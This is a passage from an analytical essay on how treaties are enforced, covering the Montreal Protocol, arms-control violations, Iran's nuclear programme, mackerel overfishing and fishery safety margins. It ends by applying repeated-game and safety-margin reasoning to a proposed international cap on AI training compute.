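A treaty can survive even a deliberate breach. The Soviet Union built another radar near Krasnoyarsk, 700 km from the nearest border and pointing across Siberia, which was a plain violation. The United States complained for years but never seriously considered leaving the treaty. It also made progress on future arms agreements, which the Soviet Union wanted, depend on the issue. This combination of patience and pressure eventually led the Soviet Union to admit the breach and agree to remove the radar.

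### Paying for compliance

The Montreal Protocol put these ideas into practice. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the banned gases. A group of experts found that most of the rest were developing countries that lacked the knowledge and staff to collect the figures. The parties treated this as a problem to fix and arranged technical help, with some success.

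They also set up the Multilateral Fund in 1990. Rich countries pay into it to cover developing countries' extra costs of meeting the limits, such as the cost of refitting a refrigerator factory. The fund lowers *g* in the deterrence condition. If giving up CFCs costs a factory $2 million and the fund pays the $2 million, the owner no longer saves anything by keeping them. The arrangement was also meant to be fair. Developing countries hold half the seats on the fund's executive committee, and the protocol gave them ten extra years to comply with the original limits.

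Under the protocol's non-compliance procedure, a country that expects to miss a deadline can report itself. A committee of ten parties finds out what has gone wrong and usually agrees a timetable with the country. The full meeting of the parties can then offer aid, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's treaty rights, including the right to trade in the controlled gases.

Russia tested the procedure in 1995, when it said that it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The claim was believable because its economy had collapsed. The parties supported international aid but, over Russia's protests, tied it to regular reports and limits on Russia's exports of the gases. Donors paid to close the factories, and production ended in 2000. The episode supports the managerial school because money solved the problem. But the parties also imposed conditions, and Russia had little to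 gain by hiding a shortfall that others would pay to fix.

Payment also does not permanently remove the temptation to cheat. The fund had paid China to close its CFC factories, but some Chinese foam makers went back to CFC-11 after the ban because it was cheap.

### Easy treaties and hard ones

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties, even with little enforcement, but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. They imagine a school board member who finds no more wrong notes at concerts by schools that have cut rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments that can't enforce a demanding treaty may sign only undemanding ones.

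They call a treaty *deep* if it makes states depart a long way from what they would have done without it. Their argument that depth requires enforcement uses a model of two countries that agree to cut tariffs. If one cheats, the other retaliates by abandoning the deal for *T* periods. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

G ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δ^T) × B

where *G* is the extra gain from cheating for one period, *B* is what the treaty is worth to each country per period, and δ is again the weight on a payoff one period away. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95. The sum in brackets is then about 1.85 for two periods of retaliation and 19 if retaliation lasts forever.

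Deeper tariff cuts raise *G* faster than *B*, so they need longer retaliation. In their example, where both countries start with tariffs of 100%, two periods of retaliation are enough to support a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37%. Permanent retaliation is also rare in practice. Ostrom and her colleagues found no community that used it to protect a shared resource.

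Arms control partly supports the argument. SALT I froze American land-based missile launchers when the United States was not building any more, and SALT II would have let each side's nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70%. Such limits are easy to keep. The naval treaties between the world wars asked for much more, and several governments cheated. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons each, against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% bigger than Japan had announced. Unclear wording or an inability to build smaller ships does not explain exceeding a tonnage limit by that much.

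Fisheries also pose a problem for the managerial school. Compliance with the rules of eleven international fisheries commissions was poor for decades. Developed countries, which could have afforded to monitor their own boats, were often the main violators. They saw little reason to restrain their crews when other countries' crews ignored the rules.

The treaty rules on oil pollution from tankers provide evidence for both sides. Until 1978 these rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where inspectors rarely saw it, and discharges were three to thirty times the limit or more. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and almost all owners complied. The new rule was clear and easy to check, as the managerial school would recommend. But ports could also detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, and detention cost the operator about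 $20,000 a day.

A treaty's depth is hard to measure because it depends on what states would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues call the Montreal Protocol shallow, citing estimates that it may have required little more than countries would have done anyway. That may be true of the 1987 version, which would have halved CFC use. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase CFCs out completely, and compliance remained high. The protocol already had trade restrictions by then, so the deeper commitments were backed by enforcement. But the main addition in 1990 was money, so it isn't clear that a deeper treaty always needs harsher punishment. Falling costs can help too. Downs and colleagues themselves think changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

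Later evidence counts against the managerial school's account of why states fail to comply. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, a treaty on air pollution in Europe, should have fit that account well, but its text was clear, the parties did not disagree about its meaning, and they had enough time to meet their targets. Unexpected events explained only a small part of the failures, and more capable governments did not comply better. This is only one treaty, and most of its members are fairly capable by world standards, so it is weak evidence about poor countries. It also doesn't show that punishment would have worked.

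### From villages to rival states

Cox and colleagues studied only communities, but they think several of the principles could plausibly apply on a larger scale. States already help write the treaties they join. They can share costs in proportion to benefits or ability to pay, as the Multilateral Fund does. They can also settle disputes with little effort or expense. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created a standing commission where officials could raise suspected violations privately, before either government accused the other in public.

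Other principles depend on conditions that rival states rarely meet. Communities that succeed usually know who is entitled to use the resource and keep everyone else out. In the review, only two of the 24 cases without clear rules about users succeeded. A village would have turned away outsiders like the squid fleet off Korea. Monitoring is also easier for farmers, who can see the canal, than for a government, which can't freely observe a rival's missile factory. Ostrom's colleagues found that people who don't know one another and can't communicate tend to overuse a shared resource, much as the pessimists had predicted.

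Graduated sanctions carry over to AI compute only if the first offence does limited damage, so a small first penalty makes no sense if that offence is a breakout. The United States could be patient about the Krasnoyarsk radar because it could see the radar and had years to respond.

How well fairness and help work also depends on why an actor cannot be inspected. They are most useful with non-parties, since better terms can persuade a state to join, as the promise of aid persuaded China and India to join the Montreal Protocol. A compute agreement could offer inducements too. If a party refuses inspectors because it fears for its secrets, money won't remove that fear, and the party needs a less intrusive inspection. Help also requires a state to admit its violation. The Montreal procedure works well for governments that report their own failures, but a government hiding a weapons programme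 will not report it.

Soviet whaling is the clearest counterexample, because the Soviet Union helped make the rules that its fleets broke. In the spring of 1993, Chayes and Chayes wrote that the parties had "complied fully" with the whaling quotas, and that whale numbers had crashed because the quotas were too high. That November, Yablokov revealed the secret Soviet catches. The quotas had been too high, but the hidden catches had also made the compliance record look better than it was. Any estimate of how rarely states cheat on purpose has the same weakness, because researchers can count only the cheating that someone has found.

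## The case that only punishment binds

People who think only punishment makes limits binding judge a rule by what happens to those caught breaking it. Inspectors, satellites and neighbours can all find cheating, they argue, but it continues unless somebody acts on what they find. The American strategist Fred Iklé made this argument in January 1961, in an article called "After Detection—What?" Governments were then discussing a ban on nuclear tests and arguing mostly about how to detect secret ones. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his warning that even a high chance of detection would not deter a state that thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

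### Iklé and the sceptics

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) considered four possible consequences of getting caught: a reaction from world opinion, a political reaction from the injured country, military measures to restore the balance, and measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion because people soon forget. He thought sanctions would worry a cautious violator more than a bold one, and that the injured country might drop them to protect policies it cared about more.

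Restoring the balance is also a weak threat. Suppose a treaty bans new missiles and one side secretly builds 100. If the other side finds out and builds 100 of its own, the cheater is roughly where it would have been without a treaty. If the other side doesn't find out, the cheater is 100 missiles ahead. Iklé described this position as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the injured side has to leave the cheater worse off than if it had complied, for instance by building 200. Iklé called this a "double sacrifice", because the injured side must both spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

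Iklé doubted that democracies would do this, but he later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, so he can't have thought arms control hopeless. The strategist Colin Gray did, arguing in *House of Cards* (1992) that rivals hostile enough to need arms control are too hostile to agree on anything useful, while states on good terms can agree easily but have little reason to. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes a related school that blames war on aggressive states rather than on weapons. On this view, peace depends on keeping peaceful states stronger, and a treaty is useful mainly if it restrains the aggressor more than anyone else.

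Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, reply that states have signed agreements when relations were bad as well as when they were good, and give the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as an example. The example is imperfect because the Soviet Union had walked out of those talks in 1983 and signed only after Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to improve relations. But the United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals with thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of Gray's claim.

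### How much detection is enough

A standard result from the theory of repeated games shows what punishment can achieve when detection is imperfect. Two states have agreed to a limit, and in each period each of them decides whether to keep it. The terms are:

- *R*, the reward each state gets per period while both keep the rule.
- *T*, the temptation, which is what a state gets in a period when it cheats and the other complies.
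- *P*, what each gets per period once the rule has collapsed.
- δ, again the weight on a payoff one period away.
- *p*, the chance that the other state detects the cheating and responds by abandoning the rule for good.

A state that always complies gets *R* in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats once gets *T* immediately. After that, it gets *P* forever with probability *p*, and otherwise the rule continues as before. Complying is at least as good when

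R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δ[pP + (1 − p)R]/(1 − δ)

and solving for *p* gives

p ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / [δ(R − P)]

T − R is the one-off gain from cheating, and R − P is what the cheater loses in each later period if the rule collapses. The remaining factor, (1 − δ)/δ, is small when states care a lot about the future.

If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the gain from cheating is 2, and a cheat who is caught loses 2 in each later period. The required *p* is 0.1 × 2 / (0.9 × 2), or about 11%. A rule can therefore survive even if most cheating escapes notice, because a cheat who is caught loses so much.

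However, it depends heavily on the assumption that punishment is certain and permanent. The table shows how much detection the same example needs when punishment is uncertain or temporary.

| Response to detected cheating | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| The other state always abandons the rule for good | 11% |
| It does so for one detected violation in four | 44% |
| It does so for one in ten | No rate is high enough |
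| It always responds, but for only five periods | 27% |
| It always responds, but for only two periods | 58% |

The third row illustrates Iklé's argument numerically. If a state expects the others to act on only a tenth of the violations they find, better satellites and more inspectors can't make it comply. The weight a state puts on the future, δ, matters as much. A leader who may lose power next year might have a δ of 0.5, and would comply only if detection and punishment were both certain.

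### False alarms and reluctant punishers

When the evidence can be wrong, harsh punishment can end a rule that every state is keeping. Suppose that in any period there is a 5% chance that a state that has kept the rule appears to have broken it. If every alarm ends the rule for good, the rule lasts 20 periods on average, even if nobody cheats. In the example, a permanent rule is worth 20 more to each state than no rule. False alarms cut this to about 14. They also make cheating more tempting, because the rule will probably collapse eventually anyway, so the detection rate needed to deter cheating rises from 11% to about 21%.

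The 2003 invasion of Iraq was a response to a false alarm, since Iraq had already suspended its weapons programmes. Iklé wanted evidence "authoritative and impartial" enough to persuade the public, and Roberts thinks the United States had often failed to provide it by 2001. It had not convinced many of its allies that the Soviet Union and its partners used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, or that a medicine factory it bombed in Sudan in 1998 was making weapons. But Roberts adds that other governments may find it easier to question the evidence than to join the punishment.

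Mistakes do less harm when punishments are short, which is one reason for the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found. But as the table shows, the shorter the punishment, the more cheating the parties have to detect.

A state that punishes cheating by abandoning the rule also hurts itself, because its own payoff falls from 3 to 1 in every later period. After the cheating, it would usually do better to accept an apology and keep following the rule, so a cheat who expects this has little to fear. With more than two parties, abandoning the rule also hurts those who did nothing wrong.

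Egel and Vaynman point out that most arms agreements rely on this punishment, because the main response they allow is to withdraw. The United States, citing Russian violations, left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights. By leaving, it gave up flights that had provided useful information about Russian forces during the conflict in Ukraine in 2014.

A penalty that affects only the violator, such as a port ban on poachers, avoids this problem. But someone still has to impose it, and most states may not care enough to do so. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's.

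### When governments caught a cheat

The record of detected violations gives this view mixed support. The United States signed the 1987 missile treaty while the illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk was still standing. Senator Malcolm Wallop, a critic of the American response to Soviet violations, complained of "quibbling over technical and legalistic trivia" and thought the real issue was the state of the American military after two decades of arms control. Yet the Soviet Union admitted the breach in 1989, although it had faced no dramatic punishment. The Soviet government had changed a great deal by then, so patience might not have worked on the government that built the radar.

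Patience did not bring Russia back into compliance. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the 1987 treaty banned. Russia denied this and kept the missile. The United States pressed its case for five years while staying in the treaty, then withdrew in 2019. The withdrawal left both countries free to build as many such missiles as they liked. In Iklé's terms, the response was at most restorative, and Russia had several years' head start.

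The threat of force achieved much more in Syria, at least at first. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But it kept some back, and international investigators blamed the government for later attacks with sarin and chlorine. Russia vetoed penalties in the UN Security Council. The United States struck an air base in 2017 and carried out further strikes with Britain and France in 2018. Reports of chemical attacks became rarer after that, though by then the government had also won back much of the country and had less reason to use chemical weapons.

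North Korea has mostly withstood the reaction to its violations. In 1992 international inspectors found that its account of its plutonium didn't match their measurements. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci believed that sanctions helped persuade North Korea to accept a deal in 1994. That deal broke down, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council has since imposed heavy sanctions, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them. The IAEA now monitors North Korea's nuclear work from outside the country. Its head, Rafael Grossi, spoke in June 2025 of "clear violations" of UN resolutions (UN News, 2025).

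These two cases also count against the strongest version of the view. If only punishment binds, other states should have started to cheat once they saw North Korea keep its bombs and Syria's government survive. Egel and Vaynman note that neither case set off a rush to acquire nuclear weapons or use chemical ones. Most states probably never wanted these weapons enough to need deterring. Some may also have been put off by how poor and isolated North Korea became.

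### Iran since June 2025

Iran is the most important recent test of punishment by force. In 2018 the United States left the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60% uranium-235, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement by failing to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites.

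On the same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, and the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

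In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran cancelled them on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution demanding information. By then, Britain, France and Germany had restored UN sanctions through the "snapback" clause of the 2015 nuclear deal.

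The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. Two days later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases in the region, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers. A ceasefire followed in April. In June the two governments signed a memorandum in which Iran reaffirmed that it would never acquire nuclear weapons and agreed at least to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. In return the United States would lift its sanctions, as the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) reports. Fighting resumed within two weeks, and the 60 days for negotiating a final deal ran out in August without one.

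Inspectors have lost track of almost all of Iran's nuclear programme. Just before the first attacks, Iran had about 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, according to IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). That 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's significant quantity of 25 kg. Inspectors had verified nearly all of it. A year later, the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was, or whether Iran was still enriching. Since the February attacks, it had visited only one of the 22 declared facilities, the Bushehr power station.

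The new plant at Isfahan is especially worrying because the agency doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. Grossi said in March that much of the 60% uranium was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images have shown vehicles regularly visiting the entrance, and the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) suggests that inspectors fear Iran is moving some of the uranium to the plant.

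On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" inspectors (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that there were no inspectors in the country, that Iran was not considering access to the bombed sites, and that the supreme leader had not authorised nuclear talks with the United States (Xinhua, *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader*, 2026).

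President Trump said in November that he would bomb Iran again "because long term, it's the only answer". The attacks set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, probably by more than any sanction had, but they did not remove the uranium or bring Iran back into compliance. The attackers wanted above all to stop Iran from building a bomb, so the case is better evidence about destroying a programme than about enforcing a rule.

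### Mackerel and the missing penalty

The north-east Atlantic mackerel fishery has almost the opposite problem. Governments announce their quotas, so anyone can tell that they are allowing too much fishing without searching for hidden boats. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises them each year on how much they can safely catch in total. The main fishing powers are the European Union, Britain, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Russia. They have never settled on a lasting way to divide the total, so most set their own quotas, which add up to more than ICES advises.

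North East Atlantic mackerel catches have exceeded scientific advice in every year but one since 1998, according to WeAreAquaculture's *North East Atlantic mackerel stock at lowest level in 20 years*. Over the past 15 years the excess averaged 39%, based on figures in the Marine Stewardship Council's *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut*. For 2025, ICES advised a catch of at most 576,958 tonnes. *Mackerel Scomber scombrus*, from Iceland's Marine and Freshwater Research Institute, gives the expected catch as 755,143 tonnes, 31% above the advised maximum.

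A country can gain by overfishing even when this reduces the total catch over time. Suppose a country with a tenth of the fishery catches an extra 1,000 tonnes this year, and this reduces everyone's later catches by 3,000 tonnes in total. The country gains 1,000 tonnes and loses only 300, its share of the later reduction. If the others retaliate by overfishing too, they harm the stock they are trying to protect.

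In September 2025 ICES advised a maximum of 174,357 tonnes for 2026, 70% below its previous advice and 77% below the expected catch. ICES (2025) explained that the stock had shrunk, that scientists had revised their view of it, and that fishing had to fall further to give the stock an even chance of recovering above its danger level by 2027. In November most members of the regional fisheries commission rejected an EU call to follow the advice. Norway, Britain, Iceland and the Faroe Islands then agreed to cut the total by 48%, as WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction* reported. The new total was about 300,000 tonnes, 72% above the advice.

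The governments did punish Russia, which had set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, or 22.5% of the total, almost five times its share in 2004. The other members of the commission limited Russia to 1,495 tonnes in international waters and barred their own ships from refuelling Russian boats that exceed this limit or taking fish from them, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). The EU, Britain and Iceland also closed their ports to those boats. The measures took effect on 28 August, too recently to judge their effect. These governments have shown that they can impose penalties when they want to, but they have imposed none on one another for exceeding the scientific advice. Buyers have also applied some pressure, and mackerel from the region has lost its label as sustainable seafood.

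ICES advises a 2027 mackerel catch of just under 352,000 tonnes, twice its advice for 2026, because the spawning stock is now above the precautionary limit (Jonassen (2026), in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*). NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) describes the same advice as an 11% cut. Both descriptions are correct because the cut is measured against what boats are actually catching in 2026. An 11% cut implies a 2026 catch of about 395,000 tonnes, more than twice what ICES advised.

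The better news about the stock also makes penalties harder to justify. Governments that ignored the 2026 advice can now say it was too strict, and a country punished for exceeding it would feel it had been punished over a false alarm. But ICES still considers the stock overfished.

The mackerel fishery is good evidence that detection alone doesn't restrain countries, but weaker evidence that punishment would, because the countries have broken scientific advice rather than a limit they all accepted. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that rivals have to want an arms control deal before they can usefully discuss how to enforce it. An agreement on how to share the catch might protect the mackerel more than a larger penalty would, and a penalty would be easier to defend once the countries had agreed.

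### The costs of force

Critics object that force can end the inspections it is supposed to support. Before Iran was bombed in June 2025, inspectors knew the size of its most dangerous stockpile to within a few kilograms, and now they don't know where it is. A government that has been bombed may also suspect that inspectors' reports will help the next attack, which makes the transparency-security trade-off worse.

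Force can also push a programme underground. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to the secret enrichment programme that inspectors later missed, although historians disagree about how much the attack contributed to that decision. In Iran, the United States is now focusing on Pickaxe Mountain, a suspected nuclear site that Trump has threatened to attack. Iran denies that it is a nuclear facility, and the country's nuclear chief, Eslami, told students that the Americans could hit the mountain "until they die", according to Naharnet's *Iran nuclear chief says supreme leader has not allowed nuclear talks* (2026).

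The third danger is war, and proposals to threaten AI projects with sabotage or attack also risk it. The 2026 war with Iran spread to the Gulf states and Lebanon and raised prices for American consumers. Vice President Vance blamed the war for his party's losses in the November elections. The Arms Control Association thinks Trump is now unlikely to escalate because both parties would resist. If so, using force once has made the threat to use it again less believable.

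Defenders of punishment answer that inspections in Iran were already failing. Iran had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021, and inspectors could record the growth of its stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% but not stop it. Defenders also point to Syria, which never rebuilt the reactor Israel bombed in 2007. A threat that works prevents the violation, so the list of known violations makes deterrence look less effective than it is. This is a fair point, though it makes the claim hard to test.

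They can also point out that punishment need not mean bombing or withdrawal. Egel and Vaynman recommend writing penalties into the agreement, so the parties can respond to cheating and still keep the rule. They cite the snapback clause in the Iran deal, which let the parties restore sanctions and lift them again if Iran complied. Downs and colleagues would add that the more a treaty demands, the stronger such penalties need to be. The sanctions on Iran did return, but they have not brought the inspectors back.

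Punishment also has to stop when the cheat complies. In the repeated-game example, suppose a state expects sanctions or attacks even if it keeps the rule, so that *R* falls from 3 to 1.5. The gain from cheating then rises to 3.5, the loss from a collapse falls to 0.5, and the detection rate needed rises from 11% to 78%. The June memorandum was meant to address this by pairing Iran's commitments with an end to sanctions and a mutual promise not to attack, but neither side has since had much reason to believe the other's promise.

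## How much hidden cheating can a rule absorb?

No monitoring system catches every violation. If the missed violations do little harm, governments can manage with imperfect inspections, and the case for limiting only what outsiders can see is stronger. If a single missed violation would defeat the purpose of the rule, inspectors have to find almost all of them, and punishing the violator afterwards achieves little.

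Negotiators usually allow for undetected cheating by including a *safety margin*. They set the limit below the level where serious damage begins, which leaves room for violations that monitors miss.

### A fishing quota with room for poachers

Biologists often describe a fish stock with the logistic model, in which a stock of *B* tonnes grows each year by

r × B × (1 − B/K)

*K* is the size at which an unfished stock stops growing, and *r* is the stock's growth rate when it is very small. A small stock has few parents and a stock near *K* has little spare food, so growth in tonnes is greatest at half of *K*. If r = 0.4 and K = 1,000,000 tonnes, a stock of 500,000 tonnes adds 100,000 tonnes a year. That is the largest catch boats can take every year indefinitely.

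Suppose the government sets the quota at exactly 100,000 tonnes and poachers take another 20,000. The total is more than the stock can replace at any size. A stock of 500,000 loses only 4% in the first year and still has about 395,000 tonnes after five. But a smaller stock also grows less, so the decline speeds up, and the fish are gone within 14 years. (This assumes that boats can keep catching the same amount as fish become scarce.)

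With a quota of 70,000 tonnes and the same poaching, boats take 90,000 tonnes. The stock's growth equals that catch at two sizes, about 342,000 and 658,000 tonnes. A stock between those sizes grows faster than boats catch it and settles near 658,000 tonnes, and a larger stock shrinks to the same level. A stock that starts below 342,000 tonnes still collapses, so this quota can absorb the poaching only if the stock starts above that size.

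At $2 a kilogram, the margin costs the boats that obey the quota $60 million a year, while the poachers earn $40 million. A stock of 658,000 has about a third more fish than one of 500,000, so each tonne is cheaper to catch. That offsets some of the honest boats' loss, but it also lowers the poachers' costs.

A lower quota can also increase poaching. Le Billon and colleagues describe rule-breakers undercutting honest fishers, and competition for dwindling fish pushing more crews into illegal fishing. If poachers take one extra tonne for every three that the government cuts from the quota, cutting it from 100,000 to 70,000 tonnes raises the hidden catch from 20,000 to 30,000, which brings the total to 100,000 and leaves no margin.

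Recovery can also attract poachers, since fish are easier to catch when there are more of them. Suppose poachers take 4% of the stock each year, which is 20,000 tonnes from a stock of 500,000. With the 70,000-tonne quota, the stock settles near 616,000 tonnes and the hidden catch rises to about 24,600. That is still safe, and this kind of poaching shrinks when the stock does. But the stock is in danger if the government sees the recovery and restores the old quota, because the largest quota that can last with poachers taking 4% is 81,000 tonnes.

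Even a large, undetected rise in the hidden catch would leave time to react. If the hidden catch jumped to 35,000 a year while the quota stayed at 70,000, a stock of 658,000 would fall by about 15% in ten years and take around fifty years to disappear. Decent surveys should show the decline long before then.

### How managers allow for unreported catch

Real hidden catches can be as large as those in the example. Daniel Pauly and Dirk Zeller estimated that the world caught about 109 million tonnes of fish in 2010, some 32 million more than countries reported, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Scientists Find That 30% of Global Fish Catch Is Unreported* (2016). Much unreported catch is legal, but Le Billon and colleagues estimated that the illicit trade alone made up 8 to 15% of the world's marine catch between 2015 and 2019.

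Some governments make an explicit allowance for hidden catch. In New Zealand, before setting the commercial quota, the minister has to subtract from the total catch limit the recreational catch, the customary Māori catch and an allowance for all other fish deaths caused by fishing, which can include illegal catch. Elsewhere, official figures often implicitly treat unreported catch as zero. *Estimating Illegal and Unreported Catches from Marine Ecosystems* (Pitcher, Watson and colleagues, 2002) calls this unacceptable. *Estimating Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated Catch in British Columbia's Marine Fisheries* (Ainsworth and Pitcher, 2005) suggests that counting unreported catch might "profoundly affect" estimates of how much boats can safely take.

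However, managers sometimes build in a margin without knowing it. They often estimate a stock's size from the reported catch and a survey that shows whether fish are becoming more or less common. If boats always report 80% of what they catch, managers using the logistic model will estimate that the stock in the example is 20% smaller than it is and that its largest sustainable catch is 80,000 tonnes. If the government sets the quota at 80,000 tonnes, the boats will report that amount and take 100,000, which the stock can just support because the underestimate offsets the underreporting.

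Rudd and Branch, in *Does Unreported Catch Lead to Overfishing?*, studied such errors by simulating fish populations and then estimating their size from faulty catch reports, using a close relative of the logistic model. Branch became interested in the problem when scientists discovered that boats had greatly under-reported their catches of southern bluefin tuna. For the stock to have followed its observed course despite the extra catch, it must have been larger or more productive than scientists thought, although Branch at first assumed that "we have been overfishing this whole time".

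The errors stop cancelling when the hidden share changes. If boats begin to report only two-thirds of their catch, a quota of 80,000 means a real catch of 120,000 and the stock collapses. According to the University of Washington's *Missing fish catch data not necessarily a problem new study says* (2016), Rudd therefore suggests spending less on counting every fish and more on surveys and on asking local people how fishing practices have changed. This works better for careless reporting than for deliberate fraud. Soviet whalers hid a much larger share of their humpback catch than of their total catch, so no single correction would have fixed their figures.

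### One weapon too many

While a fish stock is healthy, each unreported tonne of catch does roughly as much damage as the last. Other harms begin only when violations reach a threshold. A state can't destroy a city with a nuclear bomb until it has enough material to build one, which is why nuclear inspectors define a significant quantity as roughly one bomb's worth. Smaller violations do no harm individually, but enough of them add up to a bomb's worth of material.

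*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that AI is an even more extreme case. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty still gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down. But the paper says a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", because in its view superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Someone who worries mainly about AI-assisted cyberattacks could reasonably accept more risk of cheating, because one dangerous system would do less damage than ten and defenders could respond to it.

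Limits on large nuclear arsenals lie between the two kinds of harm. Woolf (2011) explains in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* that the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it could detect "militarily significant" violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Under this standard, inspectors can miss violations that are too small to matter militarily.

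During the debate over New START, officials argued that Russia could gain little by cheating. Manzo (2010) explains in *A Contentious New START* that 50 to 100 extra warheads would not have protected Russia from devastating American retaliation if it attacked. American submarines at sea would survive an attack no matter how many warheads Russia had hidden. The United States could also load spare warheads onto its existing missiles and bombers. The Associated Press (2010) reported that Defense Secretary Robert Gates told Congress that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating".

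A country that keeps spare capacity to respond to a breakout could also use it to attempt one. New START therefore limited each side to 800 launchers, of which it could deploy 700. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the limit on spare launchers was meant to stop either side from expanding quickly.

In remarks reported by The Washington Times (2010), James Miller, a Pentagon official, told senators that even large-scale cheating would not affect the submarines, but that this did not make cheating acceptable. Senator John McCain asked what the point of the treaty was if cheating had no consequences, and whether officials would say the same if Russia had two or three times as many weapons as the United States. The strategist Keith Payne objected that every administration since the 1960s had wanted more from its nuclear forces than the ability to retaliate. Supporters of the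 treaty had a reasonable answer to McCain: its limits and inspections made Russian forces more predictable, so the United States could plan its own better. Seven former commanders of American nuclear forces endorsed the treaty on those grounds.

How many warheads count as significant therefore depends on what a government wants its own weapons to do. Woolf calls the final judgement about compliance essentially political. In the 1980s, the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, citing a new missile and radars. Other analysts considered these less alarming.

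### Why a ban is harder to police than a ceiling

As Coe and Vaynman noted, a hidden stockpile of a given size matters more as the legal limit falls. The table shows how much 50 hidden warheads would add to the arsenal of a side that is otherwise at the treaty limit.

| Limit for each side | Effect of 50 hidden warheads |
|---|---|
| 6,000 (START, 1991) | 0.8% more than the other side |
| 1,550 (New START) | 3.2% more |
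| 100 (hypothetical) | 50% more |
| None | The only nuclear arsenal |

The Heritage Foundation's *New START* used this point against the treaty. It argued that inspections under the earlier START treaty only had to ensure that cheating would be insignificant next to 6,000 warheads, and that lower limits need better verification.

Bans do have one advantage for inspectors: a single banned missile proves a violation, so they don't have to count missiles as they would under a ceiling. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned all American and Soviet missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and it was the first treaty to allow American inspectors on Soviet soil, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007). But a ban needs monitoring for as long as someone could rebuild what it prohibits. Inspections under the treaty ended in May 2001, ten years after the two sides had destroyed the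 last of the missiles, and the Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that this left the treaty open to Russia's later violation.

### How better algorithms use up a compute cap

A cap on AI training has a further problem, which is that the danger threshold moves. The draft superintelligence treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a deliberately low figure that leaves a buffer against better algorithms. Suppose that dangerous systems currently need 10^27 FLOP. (Nobody knows the real figure.) The margin is then a factor of 1,000. As developers learn to get the same ability from less computing, the danger threshold falls towards the cap. If the computing needed falls by a factor of *a* each year, the margin lasts

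log(1,000) / log(a) years

which is 6.3 years if *a* is 3 and only 3 years if *a* is 10.

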